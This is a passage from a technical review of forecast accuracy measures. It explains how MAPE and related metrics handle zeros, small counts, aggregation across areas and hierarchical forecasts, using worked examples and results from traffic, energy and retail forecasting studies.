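If forecasts cannot be negative, one that is too low can miss by at most the whole true value, an error of 100%, but one that is too high can miss by any amount. When the true value is 10, a forecast of 0 is off by 100% and a forecast of 50 by 400%.

Misses of the same size still count the same in both directions once the true value is known. Forecasts of 5 and 15 are both off by 50% when the true value is 10. But the forecaster has to choose before the outcome is known, and the divisor is small in exactly those cases where the forecast turns out too high. Suppose a road is equally likely to carry 50 or 150 vehicles in the next hour:

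| Forecast | Error if 50 | Error if 150 | Expected MAPE | Expected MAE | Long-run RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 50 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 200% | 0% | 100% | 50 | 70.7 |

All three forecasts have the same MAE. RMSE is lowest for the middle forecast, and MAPE is lowest for the one that is never too high.

Forecasting zero everywhere gives a MAPE of 100%, so a model with a higher MAPE scores worse than that forecast. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Guided Cross-Modal Feature Fusion Model for Local Traffic Demand Prediction*, tested nine models of taxi and shared-bike demand in New York and Chengdu. The best model's MAE was below 4 in every test. One model had a MAPE above 100% in four of the five tests, and 173.39% in the worst.

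Their results also contain ranking reversals. On New York bike data for October, the STID model had a lower MAE than the STDN model (3.42 against 3.94) and a lower RMSE (5.00 against 5.86), but nearly twice the MAPE (79.85% against 43.68%). Forecasts that are too high in quiet periods would produce this pattern, though these overall scores can't confirm it. Zhang and colleagues warn that MAPE is unstable at low values and needs a lower bound or a filter.

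### Dropping zeros, thresholds and floors

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* gives two examples of series that contain exact zeros, monthly sales of a lubricant and monthly returns on Disney shares, and stresses that neither is unusual. The percentage error is undefined when the true value is zero, so anyone who computes a MAPE on such data needs a rule for the zeros, and the rules in use differ a great deal.

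The strictest is to refuse. EvalML, a machine learning library, raises an error if any true value is zero.

Many researchers exclude true values of zero when computing MAPE. *Mape_Maker* (2019), which describes software for simulating renewable energy forecasts, calls the need to ignore zeros an undesirable property of MAPE. *GAS-PFN* (2026), a paper on traffic forecasting, also excludes them from MAE and mean squared error, although neither metric requires it. Excluding only exact zeros leaves in the values just above zero, which distort MAPE the most.

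Others exclude true values below a threshold. *Forecaster* (2019) ignores values below 10 when computing MAPE but not when computing RMSE, so the two measures cover different sets of observations. *Demand Forecasting from Spatiotemporal Data with Graph Networks and Temporal-Guided Embedding* (2019) drops values below a threshold from both measures, on the grounds that they are of little practical interest. This removes the quietest districts from the comparison, though low values may matter little to a company that dispatches taxis. Some traffic researchers report an MAE that ignores times when the flow is below 100 vehicles. Arslan, Dağıdır and Işlak (2023), in *An overview of time series point and interval forecasting*, did not do this for their single Californian sensor, because its flow never fell very low and the threshold would have made little difference.

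Software libraries often put a floor under the denominator by dividing by the larger of $|y_i|$ and a tiny constant. The documentation for *mean_absolute_percentage_error* in scikit-learn, a Python library, has an example with true values of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The function returns a MAPE of about $1.13\times10^{14}$, or 11 quadrillion percent. Its floor is about $2.2\times10^{-16}$, so the miss of 0.1 where the true value is zero counts as a relative error of $4.5\times10^{14}$. The default floor in *metric_mean_absolute_percentage_error* from Keras, a neural network library, is $10^{-7}$, which would give about 25 million percent for the same four forecasts. Without the point where the true value is zero, the MAPE is 11.4%.

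The choice can also change the ranking. In the following example, two forecasters, S and T, forecast the traffic on five roads.

| True value | Forecast by S | Forecast by T |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 525 (5%) | 550 (10%) |
| 200 | 210 (5%) | 220 (10%) |
| 20 | 26 (30%) | 22 (10%) |
| 2 | 5 (150%) | 3 (50%) |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

S has the lower MAE (9 against 15) and the lower RMSE (12.4 against 24.1). The MAPE depends on the rule:

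| Rule | MAPE of S | MAPE of T | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop zeros | 47.5% | 20% | T |
| Drop values below 10 | 13.3% | 10% | T |
| Drop values below 100 | 5% | 10% | S |
| Floor of 1 | 58% | 56% | T |
| Floor of $10^{-7}$ | 200 million % | 400 million % | S |
| Floor of $2.2\times10^{-16}$ | $9.0\times10^{16}$ % | $1.8\times10^{17}$ % | S |

The scores span sixteen orders of magnitude, and the winner changes three times down the table. T wins when the roads with 20 and 2 vehicles count toward the score, because its percentage errors on them are a third of S's, while S wins when only the two busiest roads count.

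With a tiny floor, the first four roads have no visible effect on the score, which is the MAE over the zeros multiplied by their share of the data and divided by the floor. S wins because it forecast 1 vehicle on the empty road and T forecast 2. A forecaster who reported zero for all five roads would score 80% under either tiny floor and beat both by a factor of millions. A floor of 1 keeps the score in a readable range, but it is still a choice about how much the smallest places should count, and it should be reported.

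### Failed sensors and real zeros

Whether to mask zeros depends on what they represent. If a motorway sensor fails and records 0 for an hour in which 5,000 vehicles passed, a perfect forecast gets an absolute error of 5,000, so it is better to leave that hour out of all three measures. The case for masking is strongest for speeds, since an average speed of exactly zero over five minutes is more likely to be a fault than a measurement.

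*STGAtt* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) excludes all true values of zero from MAE, RMSE and MAPE, because zero flow often indicates a road closure or a system error and because zeros would skew the results. Zeros do skew MAPE, but in MAE and RMSE they are observations like any other. A closed road really does carry no traffic, so a forecaster who expected some was wrong. The test data also include passenger flows at 288 Shanghai metro stations, where a zero late in the evening may just mean that nobody came.

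In many cities most zeros are real. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network for Urban Spaces* (Kaiser, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) estimates traffic on streets without sensors. In its data from the cycling app Strava, 47.7% of the daily counts on Berlin streets are zero and only 1.3% are missing. Of its hourly taxi counts on Manhattan streets, 24.4% are zero and 1.0% are missing. Masking every zero in Berlin would therefore discard nearly half the data to remove the 1.3% that is missing. Some of the Berlin zeros stand for one or two cyclists, because Strava rounds its counts to the nearest five.

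Kaiser and colleagues avoid percentage measures for this reason and report how often each model estimates close to zero where the true count is zero. In Berlin, their model did so for 60.3% of the zeros, compared with 9.6% for an older neural network. A score that leaves out the zeros would not reflect this difference.

Small places lose the most data. If counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent random events) with mean $\lambda$, a fraction $e^{-\lambda}$ of them are zero, which is 37% when the mean is 1. The table also gives the share below 10, the threshold in *Forecaster*.

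| Mean count | Share equal to 0 | Share below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 36.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 96.8% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 45.8% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 0.5% |

If each place has 1,000 hours of data, masking the hours with a true value of zero leaves about 95 hours for a place with a mean of 0.1 and all 1,000 for a place with a mean of 20. The small place then has about a tenth of the large one's weight in a pooled average. A per-place average weights them equally, but the small place's score still comes only from its roughly 95 nonzero hours.

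Masking also changes the optimal forecast. By the result of Gneiting from the last section, giving zeros a weight of 0 and everything else a weight of 1 moves the target to the distribution of the outcome given that it is positive. For RMSE, the optimal forecast becomes the mean of the positive counts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid Y>0] = \frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

When hours with no vehicles are masked, the forecast with the lowest RMSE is the mean of the remaining hours. For Poisson counts with a mean of 1, that is 1.58. On the remaining hours, always forecasting 1.58 gives an RMSE of 0.81, and always forecasting the true mean of 1 gives 1.00. Over all hours, the RMSEs are 1.16 and 1.00, so masking reverses the ranking. For a mean of 0.1, the optimal forecast under masking is 1.05, more than ten times the true mean. Similarly, if only hours with at least 100 vehicles count, a forecaster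 can lower its error by never forecasting fewer than 100, even on a road that rarely has that many.

The remedy is to record separately which values are missing. *AirQualityBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record for hourly pollution readings from 3,720 stations. It removes negative and physically implausible readings, does not fill gaps, and scores forecasts only where a valid reading exists. Kaiser and colleagues give their model an indicator that distinguishes missing values from true zeros. Some true zeros are also harmless to leave out, such as a solar farm's output at night, which any forecaster gets right.

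### Symmetric MAPE

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the true value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{|y_i|+|\hat{y}_i|}$$

*Multi-Graph Convolutional-Recurrent Neural Network (MGC-RNN) for Short-Term Forecasting of Transit Passenger Flow* (2021) presents sMAPE as a simple way to fix MAPE's problem with zeros, and the M-competitions also used it. No term can exceed 200%, which limits how much a single observation can raise the average. In the example with 100 forecasts that all miss by 5, sMAPE is 2.4% and MAPE is 50.5%. The forecast for the true value of 0.1 still counts 386 times as much as each of the others under sMAPE, compared with 10,000 times under MAPE.

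The limit also removes the incentive to forecast zero for exponential outcomes. When the mean is 1, a forecast of about 0.8, between the median and the mean, has the lowest expected sMAPE. But expected sMAPE is 78.0% for that forecast, 78.4% for the median and 79.3% for the mean, so it barely separates the median from the mean, even though the mean is more than 40% larger.

When the true value is exactly zero, sMAPE is 200% for any positive forecast, whether it is 0.1 or 500. On the empty road in the example, S and T both get 200% although T's error is twice as large, and T has the lower overall sMAPE, at 53.7% against 64.3% for S. For Poisson counts with a mean of 1, a forecast of 1 has an expected sMAPE of 94%, and the zeros account for 74 of those 94 points. If the forecast and the true value are both zero, the term is 0/0, and the scorer needs another rule.

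If sMAPE treats 0/0 as zero error, zero can become the best forecast again. At a place with a mean count of 0.1, always forecasting zero gives an expected sMAPE of 19%, while forecasting the true mean gives 197%.

The name "symmetric" is also misleading, because sMAPE treats misses of equal size differently. For a true value of 100, a forecast of 110 gets 9.5% and a forecast of 90 gets 10.5%. sMAPE is symmetric only for ratios, so forecasting double the true value and forecasting half of it both get 66.7%, where MAPE gives 100% and 50%. An older version of the formula has no absolute values in the denominator, and *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that it can be negative.

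The mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) averages the arctangents of the absolute percentage errors, so no single error counts for more than $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark* (Caicedo, González and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare five forecasting methods on five years of passenger data from Bogotá's bus rapid transit system. The error of the best-adapting model settled at about 0.12 within a month and a half of the start of the pandemic. The arctangent barely changes errors this small, so 0.12 is close to a MAPE of 12%. But when the true value is zero, a forecast of one passenger and a forecast of a thousand both get 1.57. WAPE and MASE avoid this problem because neither divides by individual true values.

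## Theory and data: how summing over larger areas changes each measure

True values near zero are most common at small places, so forecasters who encounter them often merge places into larger ones, for example road sensors into districts or households into the area served by a substation. Merging removes most of these values, but it also changes every score. Absolute errors usually grow, relative errors usually shrink, and the ranking of forecasters can change.

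### Why errors partly cancel

Suppose a forecast is 12 vehicles too high on a road with 100 vehicles and 2 too low on a road with 50. Summed over both roads, the forecast is 10 too high and the true total is 150. The MAE rises from 7 to 10, while the WAPE falls from 9.3% to 6.7%.

If the forecast for the merged area is the sum of the forecasts for its parts, merging can never raise the WAPE, because the true total stays the same and the absolute value of a sum of errors is at most the sum of their absolute values. Merging can raise the MAPE, however. If the forecaster misses by 20 on a road with 100 vehicles and is exactly right on a road with 10, the MAPE is 10% for the separate roads and 18.2% for the merged ones, because the small road no longer has the same weight as the large one.

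How much cancels depends on whether the errors are related. Let $m$ places each have a mean of $\mu$ and an unbiased forecast whose error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors at any two places. For the merged area,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{m\,(1+(m-1)\rho)}, \qquad \frac{\text{RMSE}}{m\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{m}+\rho}$$

When the errors are independent ($\rho=0$), merging 100 places multiplies the RMSE by 10 and the true value by 100, so the relative error falls to a tenth. When the errors are positively correlated, the relative error never falls below $\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma/\mu$. For example, if the relative error at each place ($\sigma/\mu$) is 50%, merging 10,000 places reduces it to 0.5% with independent errors, but only to 5.0% with a correlation of 0.01.

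### Counting noise and the naive scaling trap

Counts of vehicles, customers or new infections contain noise that no forecaster can remove. If a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, its variance is also $\lambda$. A perfect forecaster, who knows $\lambda$ and reports it, therefore has an RMSE of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is a whole number, it is also the median, and the expected absolute error is

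$$\mathbb{E}\,|Y-\lambda| = \frac{2\,e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{\lambda+1}}{\lambda!} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\lambda}$$

The table gives the long-run scores of this perfect forecaster. The last column leaves out counts of zero, as many researchers do.

| Mean count | RMSE | MAE | MAE divided by mean | MAPE without zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 74% | 23% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8% | 8% |
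| 1000 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

RMSE and MAE grow about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in the mean, and MAE divided by the mean shrinks about tenfold. MAPE changes less regularly, and is lower at a mean of 1 than at a mean of 10. This is because masking removes the 37% of counts that are zero at a mean of 1, and most of the remaining counts are exactly 1, which the forecaster predicts correctly.

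Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, call it the "naïve scaling trap" to read these differences as differences in forecast quality. They demonstrated it on daily shop sales from the M5 competition, a retail forecasting contest. Working backwards from the sales, they constructed forecasts so that, for example, wherever the forecast was 2, actual sales followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 2. The forecasts were therefore equally good in every department. In a food department that sold 2.45 of each product per day on average, the MAE was 0.90 and the WAPE 37%. In a hobby department that sold 0.32, the MAE was 0.24 and the WAPE 77%. A manager who looked at MAE would wrongly conclude that the food forecasts needed work, and one who looked at WAPE would wrongly conclude that the hobby forecasts did.

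According to Tichy and colleagues, a relative error of about 70% is excellent for a product that sells once a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100 times a day. That 20% is two and a half times the minimum in the table. So if a traffic model has a MAPE of 8% on motorways and 30% on rural roads, it may be forecasting the rural roads as well as anyone could. Comparing the MAPE of two models on the same places is much less misleading, because the noise affects both in similar ways.

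Real counts usually vary more than Poisson counts, since the forecaster does not know the true mean. Tichy and colleagues write the variance as

$$\text{variance} = \mu + f\mu^{\gamma}$$

where $f$ is the strength of the extra noise and $\gamma$ is often between 1 and 2. With $\gamma=2$, the RMSE divided by the mean is $\sqrt{1/\mu+f}$. The first term shrinks as the place grows and the second doesn't, as with correlated errors. If $f$ is 0.01, the relative error can't fall below 10%.

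Their remedy is to group forecasts of similar size and compare the error in each group with the error a perfect forecaster would get on it. They group by forecast rather than outcome because a group of unusually high outcomes consists largely of cases where even a good forecast was too low.

### A scaling law for electricity demand

Electricity meters make it possible to test this on real data, because researchers can add up customers in any combination. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2017), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, had a year of hourly readings from over 180,000 residential customers of a Californian utility. They chose 56 group sizes between 1 and 100,000 customers and drew 50 random groups of each size. For each group they added up the consumption, forecast the total one hour ahead, computed the error and plotted it against the group's mean hourly load $W$. They found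 that the average MAPE closely follows

$$\text{MAPE}(W) = \sqrt{\frac{\beta_0}{W^p}+\beta_1}$$

The term with $\beta_0$ shrinks as the group grows, and $\beta_1$ sets the floor. If customers' errors were independent, $p$ would be 1 and $\beta_1$ would be 0. The theoretical model gives $p=1$, and other values of $p$ are an adjustment that improves the fit.

Their simplest model predicts the next hour from the last hour and the same hour a day earlier. The fitted values were $\sqrt{\beta_0}=45.4$, $p=0.88$ and $\sqrt{\beta_1}=1.52$, with MAPE in percent and $W$ in kilowatt-hours. Multiplying the MAPE by the load gives a rough idea of the average miss:

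| Mean hourly load | MAPE from the formula | Average miss (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh (about one home) | 45% | 0.45 kWh |
| 100 kWh | 6.2% | 6 kWh |
| 10,000 kWh | 1.7% | 170 kWh |
| 100,000 kWh | 1.5% | 1,500 kWh |

Increasing the load from one home's to 100 kWh cuts the MAPE by a factor of seven, but increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 kWh cuts it by only about a tenth. The two terms are equal at about 2,250 kWh, or a little over 2,000 homes, and adding customers beyond that point hardly lowers the MAPE.

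The floor comes from errors that customers share. If the afternoon is hotter than the model expects, thousands of air conditioners come on together and every customer's error has the same sign. Sevlian and Rajagopal's theoretical model allows for this correlation. Customers also share errors when a model misses a pattern common to all of them, such as the shape of the evening peak. Both kinds of error grow as forecasts reach further ahead. In a model that uses the last three hours of data, the floor rose from 1.06% for forecasts one hour ahead to 8.11% for four hours ahead.

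*Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models* (2025) separates the two kinds of error more directly. When the researchers summed electricity demand over 2,500 buildings, the MAPE was 2.0% if the buildings were sampled from different time periods and 28.8% if they were all from the same hour. Buildings in the same hour share their weather, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to the quality of the weather data.

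Other electricity studies find the same decline with size. On 88 local power lines, *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) found that MAPE scales as mean demand to the power −0.47, where independent, identical customers would give −0.5. The decline also appears with newer models. In *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026), Chronos-2, a model pretrained on many kinds of time series, had a peak-load MAPE of 4.53% for whole postal areas, 9.45% for substations and 16.14% for local power lines. It was the best model at all three levels, so its higher MAPE for local lines doesn't mean another model suited them better. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of energy forecasting models, also found that errors fall as more consumers are combined.

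Unit size also affects how clearly a test separates good models from mediocre ones. Sevlian and Rajagopal fitted the same law to RMSE divided by the mean load. Across five models, the value corresponding to $\sqrt{\beta_0}$ ranged only from 52.9 to 55.8, while the floor ranged from 1.19% to 2.13%. The five were therefore nearly indistinguishable for single homes, but for large groups the worst had almost twice the error of the best. Sevlian and Rajagopal suggest comparing models by their floors. They also conclude, in a remark they call "somewhat controversial", that most methods for small groups merely fit random noise. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) supports their suggestion, since a naive forecast fell further behind deep learning models for communities of 100 households than for single households. However, the three deep learning models were about equally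 good at every size.

### Forecasts that have to add up

Grid operators and retailers usually want coherent forecasts, meaning that the forecasts for small areas add up to the forecast for the whole region. Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, argues that this requirement suits only squared error, because means always add up but medians and (−1)-medians generally do not. He compares them with 95% quantiles, which generally don't add up either. If a shop chain stocks each of ten branches to meet demand on 95% of days, it holds more in total than one shared warehouse would need to do the same, because the branches rarely have their busiest days together.

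Kolassa's example has two places whose outcomes both follow the gamma distribution from the earlier section, with optimal forecasts of 2 for RMSE, 1.678 for MAE and 0.693 for MAPE. If the places are independent, their total follows a gamma distribution with shape 4, which has a mean of 4 and a median of 3.672. Its (−1)-median is the median of the gamma distribution with shape 3, which is 2.674. The next table compares the optimal forecast for the total with the sum of the optimal forecasts for the parts. Kolassa found the values for correlated places by simulation.

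| Measure | Sum of the two parts | Total, independent | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

When outcomes in the parts are positively correlated, they cancel less and the total stays almost as skewed as the parts, so the optimal forecast for the total is closer to the sum of the optimal forecasts for the parts. Negative correlation makes the total more predictable, which brings the optimal forecasts under all three measures close to the mean.

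The mismatch is large enough to change a ranking. Suppose three forecasters report the mean, the median and the (−1)-median for each of two independent places, and someone adds up each forecaster's numbers to get a forecast for the total. Their long-run scores on the total are:

| Forecast of the total | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (sum of means) | **2.000** | 1.563 | 56.5% |
| 3.356 (sum of medians) | 2.101 | **1.562** | **47.5%** |
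| 1.386 (sum of (−1)-medians) | 3.291 | 2.649 | 58.4% |

The forecaster who reports the (−1)-median has the lowest MAPE at each separate place but the highest when the scorer merges the two places before computing the measure, even though the forecasts are the same. MAE is much less sensitive to merging. The sum of medians has an MAE only 1.4% above that of the optimal forecast of the total.

Adding up independent places also brings the optimal forecasts closer together relative to the total, because the gaps between them stay roughly constant as the total grows. For the sum of $m$ independent places like these, the mean is $2m$, the median is about $2m-\tfrac13$ and the (−1)-median is about $2m-\tfrac43$. The optimal forecast for MAPE is 35% of the mean for one place, 93% for 10 places and over 99% for 100 places. Whether a forecaster reports a mean or a median can therefore decide the ranking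 in a dataset of street corners, but it matters little in a dataset of states or whole cities.

Kolassa was replying to *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023), a practical guide that covers the scale and units of the series, frequent zeros, the forecast horizon, the use of several test periods and the decisions that the forecasts serve. Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes treat it as a defining requirement that forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the whole. They do not recommend MAPE, but one of their recommendations would allow measures based on absolute error, such as MAE, WAPE or MASE. Kolassa agrees with most of the guide but objects to that recommendation. He recommends RMSE, or another measure based on squared errors, for forecasts that have to add up.

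He makes an exception for symmetric distributions, where the median equals the mean. Forecasts that are optimal for MAE then add up too, and MAE or MASE is a reasonable choice. Forecasts that are optimal for MAPE still do not add up. Hourly load in a large city may be close to symmetric, but daily sales of one product in one shop and accidents on one road are not. The two positions are therefore closer for large places than for small ones. Kolassa would rather have forecasters predict the joint distribution of all places and derive any single numbers they need from it, though he notes that methods for scoring such distributions are still at an early stage.

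*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks in short term load forecasting* (2025) summed deep learning forecasts of individual households' electricity use. The totals were less accurate than those of a seasonal naive forecast, which had a MAPE between 6.8% and 8.2% on the three test periods. The paper attributes this to the models learning the regular hours but missing spikes in consumption. Forecasts close to each household's median would produce the same pattern, because a median largely ignores rare spikes, which still add up across hundreds of homes.

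### The modifiable areal unit problem

Someone decides how to divide the map into places, and the results depend on that decision. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Its two parts are the scale effect, which comes from the size of the areas, and the zone effect, which comes from where their boundaries run.

Hornberger, Cox and Hill (2019), in *Effects of Aggregation Methodology on Uncertain Spatiotemporal Data*, studied how zone size affects forecasts of search-and-rescue missions in the Pacific. They used each zone's median monthly count over five years as its forecast, then tested the forecasts on the next two years, which had 1,080 missions. The absolute errors added up to 139 with the whole region as one zone and 584 with 212 zones. Dividing by the 1,080 missions gives a WAPE of about 13% and 54%. The MAE per zone and month nevertheless improved from 5.8 to 0.11,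 because most of the 212 zones have almost no missions.

The forecasts were also too low more often as the number of zones grew, consistent with Kolassa's argument. A zone with missions in fewer than half of all months has a median of zero, and the sum of many zeros falls short of the region's total. The zone effect appeared when Hornberger and colleagues drew 36 zones by clustering nearby missions. The errors came to 458, compared with 372 for a plain grid with over 40 zones.

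Forecasting on city maps usually involves choosing the size of a grid cell. *GridTuner* (2022) treats this size as something to optimize, because cells can be too small or too large. Very small cells contain few events, so randomness dominates the relative error and the model has little history to learn from. The model forecasts well in large cells, but anyone who needs finer detail has to split the cell's forecast evenly, which ignores the differences inside it.

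In *Enhancing crowd flow prediction in various spatial and temporal granularities*, Cardia, Luca and Pappalardo (2022) forecast bike trips in New York on square tiles of three sizes. For hourly arrivals and departures, the RMSE of their CrowdNet model rose from 5.18 with 750-metre tiles to 8.53 with 1,000-metre tiles and 11.1 with 1,500-metre tiles, as expected when each tile has more trips.

They also forecast the number of trips between each pair of tiles and divided the RMSE by the range (the largest flow minus the smallest). This normalized RMSE fell when they counted trips over longer intervals, but it rose with tile size, although relative errors should shrink when places merge. A likely reason is that the smallest tiles form 22,500 pairs and the largest only 1,600. If most pairs exchange hardly any bikes, their tiny errors lower the RMSE on the fine map, while the range depends only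 on the busiest pair. Dividing by the range therefore doesn't remove the effect of unit size.

The best model sometimes changed with the tile size as well. On bike trips in Washington in 15-minute intervals, an older model, ST-ResNet, had a lower RMSE than CrowdNet with 750-metre tiles (0.78 against 0.86) but a higher one with 1,500-metre tiles (1.45 against 1.36). In New York, CrowdNet had the lowest RMSE of four models at every tile size for hourly data, but ACMF had the lowest for all shorter intervals.

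Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Deep Traffic Prediction*, trained ST-ResNet on about 45 million taxi trips in Shenzhen, counted in half-hour slots. They divided the city into grids of 50 × 25, 100 × 50 and 200 × 100 cells. For each grid they counted trips in two ways, directly by cell and by irregular traffic zones whose totals they spread over the cells. RMSE was highest for the largest cells under both methods and fell to similar values for the middle size. For the smallest cells it kept falling with traffic zones but rose with direct counts. Training failed with a 400 × 200 grid, probably because too many values were zero.

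Zeng and colleagues note that the fall in RMSE could mean better forecasts or simply more cells. Trips average roughly 12.7 per cell and slot on the coarsest map, 3.2 on the middle one and 0.8 on the finest. If the counts were Poisson, counting noise alone would give a perfect forecaster a pooled RMSE equal to the square root of those averages, or 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9, so RMSE would halve at each step without any gain in skill. The rise on the finest map is therefore more informative, because it goes against the expected direction. The cell-level errors are consistent with this rise, since most cells on the finest map had high errors relative to their traffic, and the largest single error was twice that on the middle map.

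*A Unified Model for Spatio-Temporal Prediction Queries with Arbitrary Modifiable Areal Units* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports both RMSE and MAPE for New York taxi demand in regions of different size. Most of the models forecast demand in cells of 150 by 150 metres, and the researchers summed the forecasts for the cells in each region. The table gives the results for three of these models.

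| Average region | ST-ResNet | GWN | STRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km² | 19.14 (11.7%) | 18.80 (12.5%) | 18.68 (11.1%) |
| 0.6 km² | 24.80 (10.8%) | 24.55 (10.5%) | 24.92 (10.9%) |
| 1.3 km² | 49.85 (10.9%) | 49.72 (10.4%) | 51.93 (11.4%) |
| 4.8 km² | 126.6 (10.0%) | 117.5 (9.8%) | 131.6 (10.4%) |

RMSE rose more than sixfold from the smallest regions to the largest, while MAPE barely changed. Counting noise is probably a small part of the error at these volumes, and errors shared by neighbouring cells don't cancel when the cells are summed. Of the nine existing models compared, STRN had the lowest RMSE for the smallest regions but only the sixth lowest for the largest. For the smallest regions, GWN had a lower RMSE than ST-ResNet but a higher MAPE.

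A model that forecasts small cells well may not forecast their sum well. Chen and colleagues found that adding up ST-ResNet's forecasts for fine cells gave an RMSE 15.2% higher than training ST-ResNet on coarse cells. The scaling trap also appears in their data on freight orders, which are much rarer than taxi trips. For the smallest regions, ST-ResNet had an RMSE of 1.68 and a MAPE of 33.6% on freight, against 19.14 and 11.7% on taxis. The RMSE for freight was about eleven times lower, but the MAPE was nearly three times higher.

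## Controlled experiments with constructed data

Comparisons on real data usually change several things at once. Redrawing the grid on a city map, for example, changes the counts, their noise and the history available to each model, as well as the scores. With constructed data, researchers specify the process that generates the outcomes, so they know in advance which forecaster has better information. They can then keep the forecasts fixed and change only the measure.

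Forecasting 3.5 for every roll of a fair die gives a long-run RMSE of 1.71, an MAE of 1.5 and a MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 2 is worse on RMSE (2.27) and MAE (1.83), but its MAPE of 52% is the lowest of any forecast. Someone paid by MAPE would therefore forecast 2 for every roll, or a total of 200 for 100 rolls that add up to about 350. Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, used dice to warn against choosing a forecasting method, or rewarding forecasters, by MAPE.

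### Gneiting's volatile asset

Gneiting simulated the daily value of a highly volatile asset. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance changes from day to day:

$$Y_t = Z_t^2, \qquad Z_t \sim N(0,\sigma_t^2)$$

The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is the sum of a fifth of the previous day's value, three quarters of the previous day's variance and a constant of 0.05. A large value today raises tomorrow's variance, so calm and turbulent periods alternate. The values average 1 in the long run, but about two thirds of them fall below the mean for their day.

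Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and reports the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist always reports 0.05. The table gives their scores over 100,000 days. RMSE is the square root of Gneiting's mean squared error. The last column divides each error by the forecast instead of the true value.

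| Forecaster | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **2.25** | 0.97 | 25.8 million % | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 4.77 | 4.35 | 139.6 million % | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 2.76 | **0.96** | **1.4 million %** | 19.24 |

The statistician is plainly the most skilled of the three but wins only on RMSE. The pessimist narrowly wins on MAE because each day's distribution is skewed, with a median that is 45.5% of its mean. The statistician's forecast lies above the median and the pessimist's lies below it, and these deviations raise MAE by almost the same amount. If every day were alike, with a variance of 1, the pessimist would still win on MAE, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97.

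The MAPEs run to millions of percent because a few values are very close to zero. On those days the error is almost equal to the forecast, so a constant forecast has a MAPE of roughly the forecast times the average of $1/y$. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so the optimist's MAPE is also 100 times as large, and the MAPE ranking reflects little more than who forecast lowest.

Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge and also knows the measure in advance. He reports $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ for MAE and $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ for relative error, and his scores of 0.86 and 0.75 are the best of the four. For MAPE he reports $10^{-10}$ every day, which uses nothing he knows about the asset, and scores 100%. The pessimist's score is 14,000 times as high.

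### Five large misses

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed 15 small scenarios, each designed to isolate one way a score can mislead. In one, two models predict 100 targets between 20 and 80. Model A misses by 2 every time, while Model B misses by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the other five.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
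| MAE | 2.000 | 1.975 | B |
| RMSE | 2.000 | 6.726 | A |
| Median absolute error | 2.000 | 0.500 | B |
| MAPE | 4.5% | 4.9% | A |

The five large errors make up 76% of B's total absolute error and 99.5% of its total squared error. They do not affect the median absolute error. B's MAE is only about 1% lower, but MAE and RMSE would still rank the forecasters in opposite orders if the five large errors were anywhere between 8.7 and 30.5. B has the higher RMSE when they are above 8.7 and the lower MAE when they are below 30.5.

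B's MAPE also depends on which targets it misses badly. The published scores imply that the five it missed badly were smaller than usual, with a harmonic mean of about 39 against 44 for all 100 targets. If the same errors had fallen on the five largest targets, B's MAPE would have been about 3% and B would have won. On the five smallest, it would have been about 8%. MAE and RMSE would have stayed the same. If the targets were places, two forecasters with identical sets of errors could have very different MAPEs because one made its largest errors on cities and the other on villages.

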